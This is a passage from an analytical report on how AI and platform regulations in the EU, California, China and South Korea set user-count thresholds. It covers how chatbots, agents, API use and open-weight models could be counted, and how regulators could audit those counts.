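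The threshold also lags behind growth because it counts users only in the last three months of the year. A chatbot that launched in January and had three million daily users by March would not meet it until the year ended. The revenue tests have the same delay.

A chatbot with paying users will often reach the AI revenue threshold before the user threshold. The revenue threshold is 10 billion won, which the US International Trade Administration converts to $6.6 million. At $20 a month, or $240 a year, about 27,500 subscribers would be enough to reach it, if the test covers revenue from every country. The user threshold mainly extends the rule to free services that earn little.

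The threshold of one million daily users came from an existing law, but the revenue test for AI services was new. Mondaq's *A closer look at Korea’s foundational AI Act*, which discusses the 2025 draft of the decree, notes that South Korea's data protection law has similar user and total revenue criteria.

### The units side by side

| Rule | Number | Unit | Users who count | Who counts them | Duty to publish attached to the threshold | Who checks |
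|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 businesses; no number for end users | Registered users | Businesses established in the EU; no territory given for end users | Not specified | None | European Commission |
| California, until 30 September 2026 | More than 1 million | Monthly visitors or users | Apparently anyone, if people in California can access the system | Not specified | None | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels, through lawsuits |
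| China, AI companions | 1 million or 100,000 | Registered users or monthly active users | Users of services for the public in China | The provider | None; the provider reports to the regulator | Provincial internet regulator |
| South Korea, foreign AI companies | 1 million | Average daily users over three months | Users in South Korea | The company | None | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The thresholds differ widely even as a share of population. China's 100,000 monthly users are about one in 14,000 people, while the DSA's 45 million are one in ten. South Korea's million daily users are about one in 50, though a service with that many daily users may have far more monthly users. China's threshold can be so low because reaching it only leads to another assessment.

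None of these rules requires companies to publish their user counts, so researchers and competitors usually can't tell which services are close to a threshold. The user figures published under the DSA have many faults, but outsiders could use them to see ChatGPT's size well before it was designated.

### The detailed method in the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already has a more precise counting method. It restricts how the largest technology companies, or "gatekeepers", treat their customers and competitors. Its user threshold, in Article 3(2)(b), is 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The AI Act also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts registered business users, not active ones.

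The DMA's annex, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, defines "active user" separately for ten types of service. A person counts as an active user of a social network if they open a page or scroll, of a messaging service if they take part in a conversation, and of an operating system if they use a device that runs it.

Two of the DMA's ten definitions of an active user could fit a chatbot. Active users of a search engine engage with it at least once in the month, for example by making a query. Active users of a virtual assistant engage with it in any way, such as by asking a question or controlling a smart home device. If the Commission treated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, people who only wanted help with an email would count even if they never triggered a search.

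Business users have their own definitions. For a virtual assistant, they are the developers who offered software for it or made their apps accessible through it during the year. For a search engine, they are businesses whose websites appear in its index. The DSA doesn't count the owners of indexed websites, but a competition law has good reason to include them because they depend on the search engine for customers.

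The annex also deals with several problems that the DSA leaves to providers. A company must submit figures for logged-in users, if it has them, because these contain the fewest duplicates. If people can also use the service while logged out, the company must add a second figure that includes them, based for example on IP addresses or cookies. The Commission can then compare the two, which would have helped with a count like X's, where logged-in users and guests may overlap.

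The company must explain how it counted users, the risk that it counted too many or too few, and what it did about that risk. If the Commission doubts the figure, the company has to provide one based on another measure. The company may leave out an unusual month, but not a regular peak such as an annual sale. It can't divide a service into smaller ones mainly because they have different web addresses or serve different countries.

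Even this method leaves the count to the company, which has to find "the best approximation possible". The annex sets no minimum length for a visit and, like the DSA guidance, provides no legal basis for tracking people to remove duplicates. Services that people use for different purposes also count separately, so a company could argue over whether a chatbot's search and companion functions are one service. But a regulator would receive the method along with the number, without having to ask for it.

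### One chatbot under all these rules

Suppose an AI companion that can talk and make pictures has 3 million registered users, 900,000 monthly users and 150,000 daily users in each of the EU, China, South Korea and California. The company that offers it is based outside all four markets. Another 12,000 EU businesses have registered to use the company's model through its API.

| Rule | Relevant figure | Result |
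|---|---|---|
| China | 3 million registered, 900,000 monthly | Above both thresholds, so the company must file a safety assessment |
| South Korea | 150,000 daily | Below the user threshold, though revenue could still require an agent |
| California, old rule | 900,000 monthly in the state, 3.6 million in all four places | Above the threshold if users outside California count |
| California, current rule | None | Covered whatever its size |
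| EU AI Act | 12,000 registered businesses | Presumption of high impact through reach, but the Commission still has to decide on systemic risk |
| DSA | 900,000 monthly | Far below 45 million, even if the companion counts as a platform or search engine |
| DMA | 900,000 monthly | Far below 45 million |

One in six of the companion's monthly users opens it on an average day. At that rate, it would reach China's monthly threshold with about 17,000 daily users. It would need a million daily users to reach South Korea's threshold, which would mean six million monthly users, or more than a tenth of the country's population.

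The company could also change some of these results without losing any active users. Closing 2.1 million dormant accounts in China would leave it with 900,000 registered users, below the threshold of one million, although its monthly users would still trigger the assessment. In the EU, closing 2,001 unused business accounts would leave 9,999, below the AI Act's number. That might not work if the Commission interprets "has been made available" as including former customers. This question would not arise if the AI Act counted active users.

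## Counting the people an AI system reaches

A count of active users leaves out dormant accounts, but it requires a definition of active use for an AI system. A person may type a question, glance at a summary they didn't request, or have a program search for a cheaper television while they sleep. The DSA's counting steps work well for people who type questions into a chatbot, but they work less well for assistants and agents and fail when a model reaches people through another company's product.

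### Chatbots and their prompts

In some ways a chatbot's users are easier to count than a shop's. The company running the chatbot receives every prompt on its own servers and can record the time and usually the account. People also send prompts deliberately, so the company doesn't need a minimum visit time to exclude those who opened the page by mistake. It can count everyone who sent at least one prompt in the month and received an answer, which is close to how the DSA defines a search engine's active users.

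A company has to count its users before it deletes its usage records. Lorente and Gardhouse report that ChatGPT keeps temporary chats for 30 days. If a company deletes the usage records along with such chats, it can't wait until the end of a six-month period to work out how many people were active in each month. But it can store the monthly totals without keeping anything that people wrote.

Some people see a chatbot's content without sending a prompt. For example, a visitor can browse ChatGPT's public directory of custom GPTs and leave. Lorente and Gardhouse find it unclear how much interaction, or how many return visits, would make someone an active recipient of these GPTs. If the Commission ever treated the directory as a platform, browsing it would probably count under the standard that the General Court applied to shoppers in *Zalando*.

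People who use a chatbot without an account are harder to count, as they are on any website. A company that counts IP addresses will treat a family of four sharing a home connection as one user. It may treat a commuter who uses the chatbot at home, on the train and at the office as three. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody can tell by how much from the addresses alone.

### One person with several accounts

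Accounts don't always correspond to people. *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes two products under one name, a mass-market information service and a paid professional tool. An office worker may use an employer's account all day and a private one in the evening. The provider often can't link the two accounts, because the worker signed up with different email addresses and the employer's contract may limit what the provider can do with staff data.

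Suppose a chatbot has 40 million active private accounts and 8 million active work accounts in the EU. The total of 48 million is over the DSA's threshold of 45 million. But if more than 3 million of the people with work accounts also use a private one, the chatbot has fewer than 45 million users. Those 3 million are only three in eight of the people with work accounts, and people who use a chatbot at work seem more likely than most to use it at home.

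Couples who share a paid subscription cause the opposite error, since the provider counts two people as one. The provider could survey a sample of users about both habits and correct its total. Without such a survey, the number of accounts is only a rough estimate of the number of people, even if the provider's records are perfect.

### Assistants inside other products

Many people now come across AI in products they opened for another reason. A search page may show an AI-written summary above the links, an office program may summarise a long email before anyone asks, and phones and messaging apps have assistants. In each case, the company could count everyone who has access to the AI feature, everyone who saw its output, or everyone who requested something from it.

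An office program might have 50 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 35 million see AI summaries and 6 million type a request to the assistant. The assistant would reach a threshold of 45 million only if everyone with access to it counted as a user.

Counting everyone with access to a service is too broad. Recital 77 of the DSA refers to people who "engage with the specific service", and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that people who could open a custom GPT but don't should not count. Yet they would count every ChatGPT user towards the total for its search feature. These positions are hard to reconcile, because someone whose prompts never trigger a search has engaged with that feature no more than someone who never opens a custom GPT has engaged with custom GPTs.

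Choosing between counting people who saw AI output and counting people who requested it is harder. In its *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, the Commission considered shops that mix their own offers with other sellers'. It counts everyone who visits the shared interface, even those who came only for the shop's own goods, because they will necessarily see the other sellers' offers. The same reasoning would include everyone who opens a page with an AI summary at the top, but not people whose searches produced no summary. A search company can tell the two groups apart from its records.

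Unrequested output can also change what people do. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on links to other websites. These readers matter for a law that aims to limit risks to public information, whether or not they wanted the summary. A count of requests would be more useful for a law on emotional dependence, since search summaries seldom make people emotionally dependent. A company could report both numbers at little extra cost.

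It may also be unclear which company should count someone as a user. When Apple's assistant, Siri, passes a question to ChatGPT, the person is using Apple's phone and assistant, but OpenAI's model writes the answer. The DSA's exclusion for incidental use doesn't clearly apply. If OpenAI counted these people, it might be unable to tell which of them also used the ChatGPT app that month, unless they had connected their accounts.

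### Agents that work without a prompt

An AI agent is a program that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks, often over many steps. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are personal agents that can also act on their own initiative. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working after its owner closes the chat, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals".

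Agents now affect EU counts directly, because OpenAI extended its Dots agents to the European Economic Area on 2 December. Dots can, for example, watch several websites for apartments that fit the owner's budget, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Suppose an owner gives a Dot that task in October and sends no prompt in November, but reads a list of apartments the Dot sends that month. The owner has seen the service's output in November, which would satisfy a test based on exposure, like the DSA's test for platforms. The test for search engines also requires a query, and the owner submitted theirs in October. It is unclear whether a standing instruction counts as a new query each time the agent acts on it.

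If the Dot searches every day in November and finds nothing worth reporting, its owner has neither asked nor seen anything that month. Counting the owner as active would treat the software's activity as a person's. An owner who forgot to switch the agent off could stay in the total for years.

The most sensible rule would count an owner in any month when they gave the agent an instruction, approved an action or opened something it sent. A company can easily record instructions and approvals. It may not always know what people opened, because owners can also reach their Dots through Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI might know that a message arrived there but not whether anyone read it.

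Counting everyone who has an agent would be much easier but much less informative. OpenAI switches Dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. An employer with 20,000 staff could therefore add 20,000 people to the count before any of them had used a Dot.

The figures for Muse show how much the choice of unit matters. On 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This is the number that most people have since repeated. Some headlines called these account holders users, including those of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, and Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Сизов also reports Zuckerberg's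 estimate of daily use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives weekly figures from internal Meta data for a few weeks after the launch.

| What Meta counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People who set up an account | More than 10 million | CNA |
| People who used Muse "in some way" in a week | More than 4 million | The Information |
| People who gave Muse at least one prompt in a week | More than 3 million | The Information |
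| People who use Muse daily | About 25% of those who created one, or roughly 2.5 million | Сизов |

Roughly a million people, or a quarter of the weekly users, used Muse without giving it a prompt. They may have read its suggestions or approved its actions, but using it "in some way" could cover almost anything. A law that counted only people who gave prompts would exclude all of them.

None of these figures measures monthly use. For a product this new, the number of accounts may be fairly close to the number of people active in the first month, since people presumably try an agent when they set it up. The gap will grow as some owners lose interest. The figure of 10 million also covers only North America, so it can't be compared with a European threshold.

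The DSA's six-month average is also hard to apply to a service that grows quickly after launch, because Article 24(2) doesn't specify how to treat a service less than six months old. An agent with 50 million EU users in each of its first two months has an average of 50 million if the company divides by two, and 16.7 million if it divides by six. The Commission could settle this in a delegated act, along with what unit to count for agents. Prighter's *Recital 77* allows for a method "reflecting the nature of the service" and the way people interact with it.

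### Agents as visitors to other websites

Agents also make it harder for the websites they visit to count their users. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords their owners have stored. If a Dot signs in to a marketplace, the visit comes from a customer's account, although a program is reading the listings.

The marketplace may leave bots out of its count, and an agent is automated. But unlike a scraper, which copies pages for a company's database, a Dot may pass what it finds to a particular person who then buys something. That person has received the marketplace's information indirectly. The exclusion for incidental use doesn't settle whether that person counts as a user, since it covers links and search indexes, not an agent's summary.

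The best answer probably depends on what the owner sees. If the agent shows the owner a seller's photographs and description, they have seen roughly what the marketplace would have shown them. If it reports only that the best price is €300, the marketplace has had little chance to influence them. Unfortunately, the marketplace can see which pages the agent opened but not what the owner received. The agent's provider has that information.

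Until someone sets a rule for counting people who reach a website only through AI agents, websites can count them in whichever way suits them. A marketplace with 46 million recipients, 2 million of whom came only through agents, could exclude those 2 million as bots and report 44 million.

Agents can also cause errors in the other counting steps. An agent browsing from a data centre in Virginia may look like an American visitor even though its owner lives in Lyon. If the agent doesn't sign in, a site may count its owner twice, once through the agent and once through the owner's phone. An agent searching for apartments could add its owner to the totals of twenty property websites in an afternoon, including some the owner has never heard of.

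Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a future in which agents gather information and people no longer see the sources. Websites would then record fewer visitors, even though their content still reached people. Some of the sites' influence over what people see would shift to the agents' providers, so a regulator would have more reason to count the agents' owners than the sites' remaining visitors.

### Use through an API

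The provider of a chatbot or an agent has some direct contact with the user, but a company that sells a model through an API usually has none. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, describes Anthropic's platform, where companies connect their own tools to its Claude models, and gives the example of a retailer's customer service bot. The retailer knows which shoppers used the bot, while Anthropic receives requests from the retailer.

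The number of requests doesn't show how many people an AI system reaches. A shopper arguing with a retailer about a refund may generate thirty requests, while a newspaper may use one request to write a summary that 100,000 people read. The retailer could attach a code to each shopper's requests so that Anthropic could count the codes. But if the same shopper also used a bank's helpdesk, the bank would attach a different code, and Anthropic would count the shopper twice.

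Anthropic's accounts suggest how important this kind of use can be. Customers who paid by use brought in about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue, more than four-fifths of the total, and subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's confidential filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic expected usage to provide the vast majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

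These figures show that the provider's own app may be a minor part of its business, and that a law that covered only the app could miss most of what customers pay for. They don't show that four-fifths of the people Claude reaches are using another company's product. Some customers who pay by use have their own employees work with Claude directly, and people who use the free chatbot bring in no subscription revenue, however many there are.

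Other companies also often stand between the provider and the deployer. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's cloud services rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Amazon and Google also collect these customers' payments for Anthropic. OpenRouter, another intermediary, passes requests from more than 5 million developers to over 300 models from more than 60 providers, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025).

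A student's question could therefore go through a homework app to OpenRouter, and then to the company running the model. Only the app's developer would know that the student existed, but the developer might not know which company's computers produced the answer.

According to the same filing, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so a regulator could learn something about nearly a quarter of the company's sales by questioning two businesses. But if those customers sell to other businesses, they may not know who the final users are either.

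### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can run it on their own computers. The developer may then receive no information about how the model is used. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy and control among the reasons for choosing such models. If a hospital runs one on its own computers to keep patients' questions in the building, the developer can't count those patients.

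Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people these open-weight models reach. The best recent evidence comes from OpenRouter, which records use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Open-weight models processed about a third of its tokens in late 2025 and a majority by mid-2026, according to NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarises a Mozilla report. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), puts their share of tokens from named models at 69.1% in one recent week.

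Open-weight models' two-thirds share is a share of use on OpenRouter, not of all AI use. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to choose among many models, so they probably care more about price than most businesses do. Its data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, companies that buy from Anthropic or through Amazon, and organizations that run a model privately, such as a hospital. The data do show that open-weight models are a serious commercial choice, so a counting rule that couldn't cover them would have a large gap.

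### Three deployers and a threshold

Even if every deployer counted its users perfectly, a regulator might not be able to tell from their reports whether a model had reached a threshold. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether a model reaches 45 million people in the EU. Each month, 30 million people there use the model provider's own app. Three other companies build products on the same model and report 12, 10 and 8 million users.

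The four figures add up to 60 million, which is the right answer if nobody uses more than one of the products. But all 30 million users of the deployers' products might also use the provider's app, and then the model reaches only 30 million people. In general, the number of distinct people is at least as large as the biggest single figure and no larger than the sum:

max(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄) ≤ distinct people ≤ n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄

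Here the true number of users is between 30 and 60 million, and the 45 million threshold is exactly in the middle. More accurate counts from each company wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about how much their users overlap. If more than 15 million of the 60 million are duplicates, the true number is below the threshold. Someone who uses the app and one other product adds one duplicate, and someone who uses all four products adds three.

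A statistician might try to estimate the overlap by assuming that people choose the four products independently of one another. The share of people who use none of them is then the product of the shares who don't use each one. With N potential users, in millions, the estimate is:

distinct people = N × [1 − (1 − 30/N)(1 − 12/N)(1 − 10/N)(1 − 8/N)]

The result depends heavily on who the potential users are.

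| Potential users | Estimated distinct people | Above 45 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole EU population, about 450 million | 57.4 million | Yes |
| 100 million | 49.0 million | Yes |
| 70 million | 44.8 million | No |
| 60 million | 42.7 million | No |

Using the whole population is clearly wrong, since it treats a baby and a software engineer as equally likely to use each product, but no other number is obviously correct. A provider could defend 70 million potential users and a regulator 100 million, and each would get the answer it preferred. The overlap also depends on the products: a homework helper and a pension adviser would share few users, while two coding tools might share many.

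### Possible counting rules

The simplest rule would count only direct users. The provider in the example would report 30 million, and both it and each of its deployers would stay below the threshold. A competitor with 46 million users of its own app and no deployers would take on the heavier duties, although its model might reach fewer people. A provider could also lower its figure by closing its app and sending customers to its deployers.

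This rule has the advantage of placing the duties on the company that designs the product people see. A deployer can change a helpdesk's instructions or add a warning, which the model provider often can't do. Counting direct users therefore suits risks that arise mainly from a product's design. It suits a political slant in the model much less, since every product built on the model could carry that slant.

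Adding the deployers' figures would give 60 million and put the model over the threshold. The sum includes everyone the companies counted, but with many deployers it can be far too high. If the same 4 million people each used all fifteen apps built on one model, the sum would also be 60 million. This rule would most burden providers whose models are used in many small products with the same customers.

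A regulator could reduce that unfairness by treating the sum as a presumption. The provider would count as above 45 million unless it showed that more than 15 million of the 60 million were duplicates. The General Court accepted a similar presumption about Zalando's visitors, but Zalando held its own records. A model provider has a right to inspect its deployers' customer lists only if its contracts grant it, so the case for a presumption is weaker here.

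A survey could estimate the overlap without any exchange of customer lists. A regulator would ask a random sample of EU residents which of the four products they had used in the past month, then calculate the share who had used at least one. If the true number were 49 million, about 10.9% of the population, a sample of 2,000 people would have a margin of error of about 6 million, giving a range of roughly 43 to 55 million, which includes the threshold. With a sample of 10,000, the margin would fall to about 2.7 million, and the whole range would be above the threshold.

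Inaccurate answers would be a bigger problem than sample size. A bank's customers may not remember using its helpdesk, or realise that software wrote the answers. Even regular users can be wrong about what they use. Hoeijmakers writes that he uses ChatGPT every day but not its search feature, although ChatGPT can run a search without being asked. A survey could instead record which apps and websites consenting volunteers open, but people who agree to this may not be typical. It would also be hard to ask about four hundred products rather than four, so a regulator would have to limit the survey to the largest deployers and make an assumption about the rest.

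Counting business customers, as the AI Act does, would avoid the overlap. In the example, though, the count would be three even if each deployer had a hundred users. Companies can make the count more informative for investors without making it a much better measure of how many people a system reaches. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported in its filing that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. A software firm could spend that much on AI for twenty engineers, while a city might spend less on a helpdesk that serves most of its residents.

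Volume is the other measure a provider already has, because it bills customers for the tokens they use. It requires no deduplication, and a regulator could check it against invoices. But it measures computing, which can grow even if the system reaches no one new. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes attributes Anthropic's growth partly to "more agents to complete more steps". If a coding agent used 50 million tokens a month for one programmer and a helpdesk used 2,000 for each customer, the programmer would count as much as 25,000 helpdesk customers.

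Token volume can also fall while the audience grows. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, told Ortiz that OpenAI was improving the "token efficiency" of its models, which helped it offer Dots to more subscribers. Under a threshold measured in tokens, that change would count as a reduction in the model's reach. Tokens would still be a useful warning sign, because a provider whose API handles very little text can't be producing many individual answers for people through its deployers.

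Of these measures, the deployers' own counts come closest to the number of people reached. When the total is near the threshold, a survey can estimate how many people were counted more than once. These counts are also the most expensive to collect, and a regulator can only ask deployers it knows about. If the provider in the example published its model's weights, a fourth company could download them and serve 20 million people without appearing in the provider's API records, customer list or token count.

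## Verifying an AI company's count

The closer a user count is to the threshold, the more carefully a regulator needs to check it. Roblox declared 46.6 million users, so it would fall below the 45 million threshold if it had wrongly counted about 3.4% of them. For ChatGPT, with 185.6 million users, OpenAI would need to have wrongly counted about three quarters. An outside estimate that could be off by 30% can't show whether Roblox is over the threshold, but it is accurate enough to confirm that ChatGPT is.

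The table applies the same calculation to other services, including Reddit, for which PPC Land gives the declared figure.

| Reported users | Error that would change the result |
|---|---|
| 30 million (invented example) | The company missed 33% of its true audience |
| 40 million (invented example) | The company missed 11% of its true audience |
| 44 million (invented example) | The company missed 2.2% of its true audience |
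| Roblox, 46.6 million | The company wrongly counted 3.4% |
| WhatsApp's Channels, 51.7 million | The company wrongly counted 13% |
| Reddit, 57.2 million | The company wrongly counted 21% |
| ChatGPT, 185.6 million | The company wrongly counted 76% |

These percentages measure total error, in which overcounts and undercounts can cancel out. A company that counts 5% of its users twice and misses another 5% who have no account may publish almost the right number. If it then fixes only one of those mistakes, its figure becomes less accurate. A regulator should therefore ask about each kind of error separately.

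### The company's own records and app store data

Only the company's own records are precise enough for a case like Roblox, but each kind leaves some people out. Login records show which accounts were active, but not how many people used them. Billing records leave out people who use the free version, but they are harder to falsify because the payments also appear in bank statements and tax returns. Billing records also give a rough minimum, so a chatbot with 6 million active paying subscribers in the EU can't plausibly report 4 million users. However, a contract for 5,000 staff doesn't show how many of them ever opened the chatbot.

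Server logs record every request, including those from people without accounts, and can show whether the chatbot searched the web. But they identify browsers and internet connections, not people, and the company may delete them before an auditor can examine them.

App telemetry is the usage data that an app sends back to its maker. It can show whether someone opened an answer or scrolled through it, which helps when a law counts people who saw something. It misses people who block it, and an app can send data in the background while nobody is looking at the phone.

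App store data come from Apple and Google, so the AI company can't alter them. They show downloads by country, but many people download an app and never return to it, while others use only the website. If downloads double while the reported user count stays flat, the regulator should ask why, although the downloads alone don't prove that the count is wrong.

### Estimates of web traffic

The most careful published test of traffic estimates is *Measuring user interactions with websites*, which compares Similarweb's figures for 86 websites with those from Google Analytics, a tool that site owners install on their own pages. Over the year to August 2020, Similarweb's number of unique visitors was on average 38.7% lower than Google Analytics' number, and lower for 95% of the sites. These results exclude five other sites, which were dropped because the two sources differed by orders of magnitude.

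An undercount of 38.7% would make a service with 60 million visitors appear to have fewer than 37 million. The error varies, so a regulator couldn't correct for it with a single adjustment. The paper cites a Czech comparison in which Similarweb tended to report too much traffic, and its figures were within 30% of the other measure for only 49% of 487 sites.

Google Analytics is an imperfect measure too. It counts browser cookies and Similarweb counts devices, so both can count one person several times. Similarweb's lower figure may sometimes be closer to the number of people. The test also predates ChatGPT and covers only websites, while many people use chatbots through apps. Sensor Tower's estimates suit a chatbot better because they now cover unique users across mobile apps, mobile web and desktop web together (Digital Today, 2026).

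A regulator could find out how accurate a measurement firm's estimates are by comparing them with audited counts. SparkToro's *Which 3rd-Party Traffic Estimate Best Matches Google Analytics?* tested four such firms using Google Analytics data that more than 1,000 people shared from their websites. A test on the 28 designated services would be much smaller, and all of them are huge, so the results might not apply to a service with 10 million users.

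Outside measures of chatbots differ even on market share. Similarweb gives ChatGPT 56.4% of web traffic (Qué!, *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año*, 2026). The analytics firm Statcounter put its share at 80.48% in September (Belfiore, *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*, 2026). Another measure, which covers traffic sent by AI tools, gave ChatGPT 95% in August (Loupia, *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, 2026).

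Similarweb measures visits to the chatbots, while the two higher figures are for visits that chatbots send to other websites. A chatbot that gives few links will have a low share of those visits even if it is popular. Loupia notes that fewer than 3% of the August visits came from Gemini, although Google claims a billion monthly users for its app. A regulator can't use any of the three percentages to determine how many people use a chatbot.

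### Audience panels and surveys

National audience panels come closer to counting people. Médiamétrie, a French measurement company, tracks what nearly 10,000 people aged 11 and over do online and combines this with other data. It counts each visitor only once in a given month, wherever they connect. According to Médiamétrie's *Audience Internet Global en France en juillet 2026* (2026), 28.4 million people in France used OpenAI's websites or apps in July 2026, about 48% of people aged 11 and over.

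France has about 15% of the EU's population. If the French used ChatGPT's search as much as other Europeans do, OpenAI's EU count would imply about 28 million users in France, almost exactly Médiamétrie's 28.4 million. The close match is partly luck, since Médiamétrie's panel includes people who never triggered a search and France may not be typical. But Médiamétrie's figure for just one of the 27 member states is 63% of the DSA's threshold, so ChatGPT is very unlikely to be below the threshold. Once OpenAI publishes its count by member state, as designated services must, a regulator can compare the French figures directly.

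The panel also shows how much double counting can inflate a total. In July, 20.6% of OpenAI's French visitors used a computer and 90.2% used a mobile device. A company that added the two groups would get 110.8% of the true number, so it would count 45 million people as almost 50 million. The same mistake would inflate Google's audience by 54% but Snapchat owner Snap's by only 1%, so a regulator can't use one standard correction for every service.

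Even a good panel is too imprecise for a service like Roblox, which is only 1.6 million users above the threshold. With a simple random sample of 10,000 people, the margin of error at that level is about 2.6 million users. Combining panels from several countries would reduce the sampling error, but not any errors the panels share.

Panels can miss whole products. *AI Usage Statistics* (2025), which the trade body IAB UK publishes using data from the British panel Ipsos iris, reports that 26.4 million people in the UK used AI tools in April 2026. That count leaves out AI inside Google Search and WhatsApp, and the iPhone and iPad apps of Gemini and Copilot. The Google Search omission is large, because about 30% of UK searches show an AI summary, according to *From apps to AI search* (2025) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Published figures can also contain errors. IAB UK's page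 gives the AI search service Perplexity a monthly audience of "668M", about ten times the UK's population.

Some measures cover only one type of device. Comscore (2026), a US measurement company, counted 33.9 million American desktop visitors to ChatGPT in March 2026. In France, a desktop count would miss about four-fifths of OpenAI's audience. Other measures count visits rather than people. Ofcom reports 1.8 billion British visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, an average of 225 million a month, which could be 15 million people visiting 15 times each or 22.5 million visiting ten times.

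Outside firms also change their methods. The French panel had nearly 20,000 members aged two and over in December 2025, according to GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025). In January 2026, Médiamétrie switched to the smaller panel without young children, as it announced in *Audience Internet Global Janvier 2026* (2026).

Médiamétrie's *Young people at the forefront of the conversational AI revolution* puts ChatGPT's French audience at 21.6 million in September 2025, so OpenAI's audience there grew by about 31% in ten months, while its EU search count grew by 54% in a year. The new panel and the different periods may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI's count could also have grown because ChatGPT searched the web for more of its existing users.

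Surveys can include people whom panels miss, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In the European Central Bank's surveys this year, 52% of workers said they used AI (The Brussels Times, *AI makes its way into the office*, 2026), while 44% said they used it at least once a week and 18% daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026). A regulator with a monthly threshold would need to ask about use in the past month.

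Surveys and panels can also give different figures for the same product. The *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), produced for the French telecoms regulator Arcep and other public bodies, surveyed 4,145 people in June 2025. Of those who used AI, 63% said they used ChatGPT, according to The Connexion's *AI usage on the rise in France* (2026). In Médiamétrie's panel that September, ChatGPT reached 88% of the 24.5 million people who used any chatbot. Applying the survey's share to those 24.5 million would give ChatGPT 15.4 million users instead of 21.6 million. The two groups of AI users aren't identical, but the difference is too large to ignore when a count is near the threshold.

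### A procedure for checking a count

A regulator could combine the company's records with outside evidence in six steps.

1. The company writes down its definition before the counting period starts. For ChatGPT's search, this might be "a person in the EU who, during the calendar month, sent at least one prompt for which ChatGPT searched the web and displayed an answer". The definition should also cover people without accounts and tasks that an agent runs by itself.
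2. The company saves the query, meaning the code that produces the count, and the data it ran on. Running the same code on live data a year later would give a different result, because people close accounts and companies delete logs.
3. The auditor reruns the query. This catches wrong arithmetic and invented numbers, but not data that leave out the whole Android app. To test for gaps, the auditor picks 500 active customers from the billing system and looks for them in the saved data. If all 500 are there, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such customers are missing.
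4. The auditor tests how the company handles duplicates and bots.
5. The auditor compares the result with an outside estimate, and asks for an explanation if the gap is larger than the estimate's usual error.
6. The company publishes the figure with an error range.

OpenAI has publicly explained part of its definition of a search, though not in its DSA report. At a press event in November, a ChatGPT product manager said the company counts any user query that triggers a web search as a search, according to Le Fil IA's *OpenAI affirme que ChatGPT rattrape Google dans la recherche en ligne* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Verge article. OpenAI was comparing its search volume with Google's, so its DSA count may use another definition. If it uses this one, the count includes people who never chose to search. OpenAI gives the DSA figure as "approximately" 185.6 million, without a range.

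An auditor can test the company's method for removing duplicates on people who log in. Suppose a million account holders used a chatbot through 1.3 million browsers. The auditor removes the account names and applies the method the company uses to match logged-out visitors. If the resulting count is 1.2 million people, the method has removed only a third of the 300,000 duplicates. Logged-out visitors may behave differently, so the result provides only a rough correction. The company would also need a legal basis under data protection law to use the records this way.

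To test whether a company's count excludes bots, the auditor can have, for example, a hundred people and a hundred scripts use the chatbot without logging in, then check which of them are counted. The scripts should vary, since a company may recognise simple ones but miss those that imitate people.

Suppose a company reports 43.5 million users for its chatbot. It started with the 52 million accounts and browsers in its records, then subtracted 1 million bots and 7.5 million duplicates. The auditor's tests suggest 0.6 to 1.2 million bots and 4.5 to 8 million duplicates, which puts the true number between 42.8 and 46.9 million. The company's figure is possible but close to the bottom of that range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the duplicates, so the auditor should spend any further time on those rather than on the bots.

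If the range still includes 45 million after that, the regulator needs a rule for deciding. It could use the middle of the range, which here is just under 45 million, or the top, which fits the General Court's greater tolerance for overestimates. Using the top would also give companies a reason to improve their records, since a narrower range could keep them out of the higher tier. The regulator should announce its rule before it sees any figures.

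### Signs of a bad count

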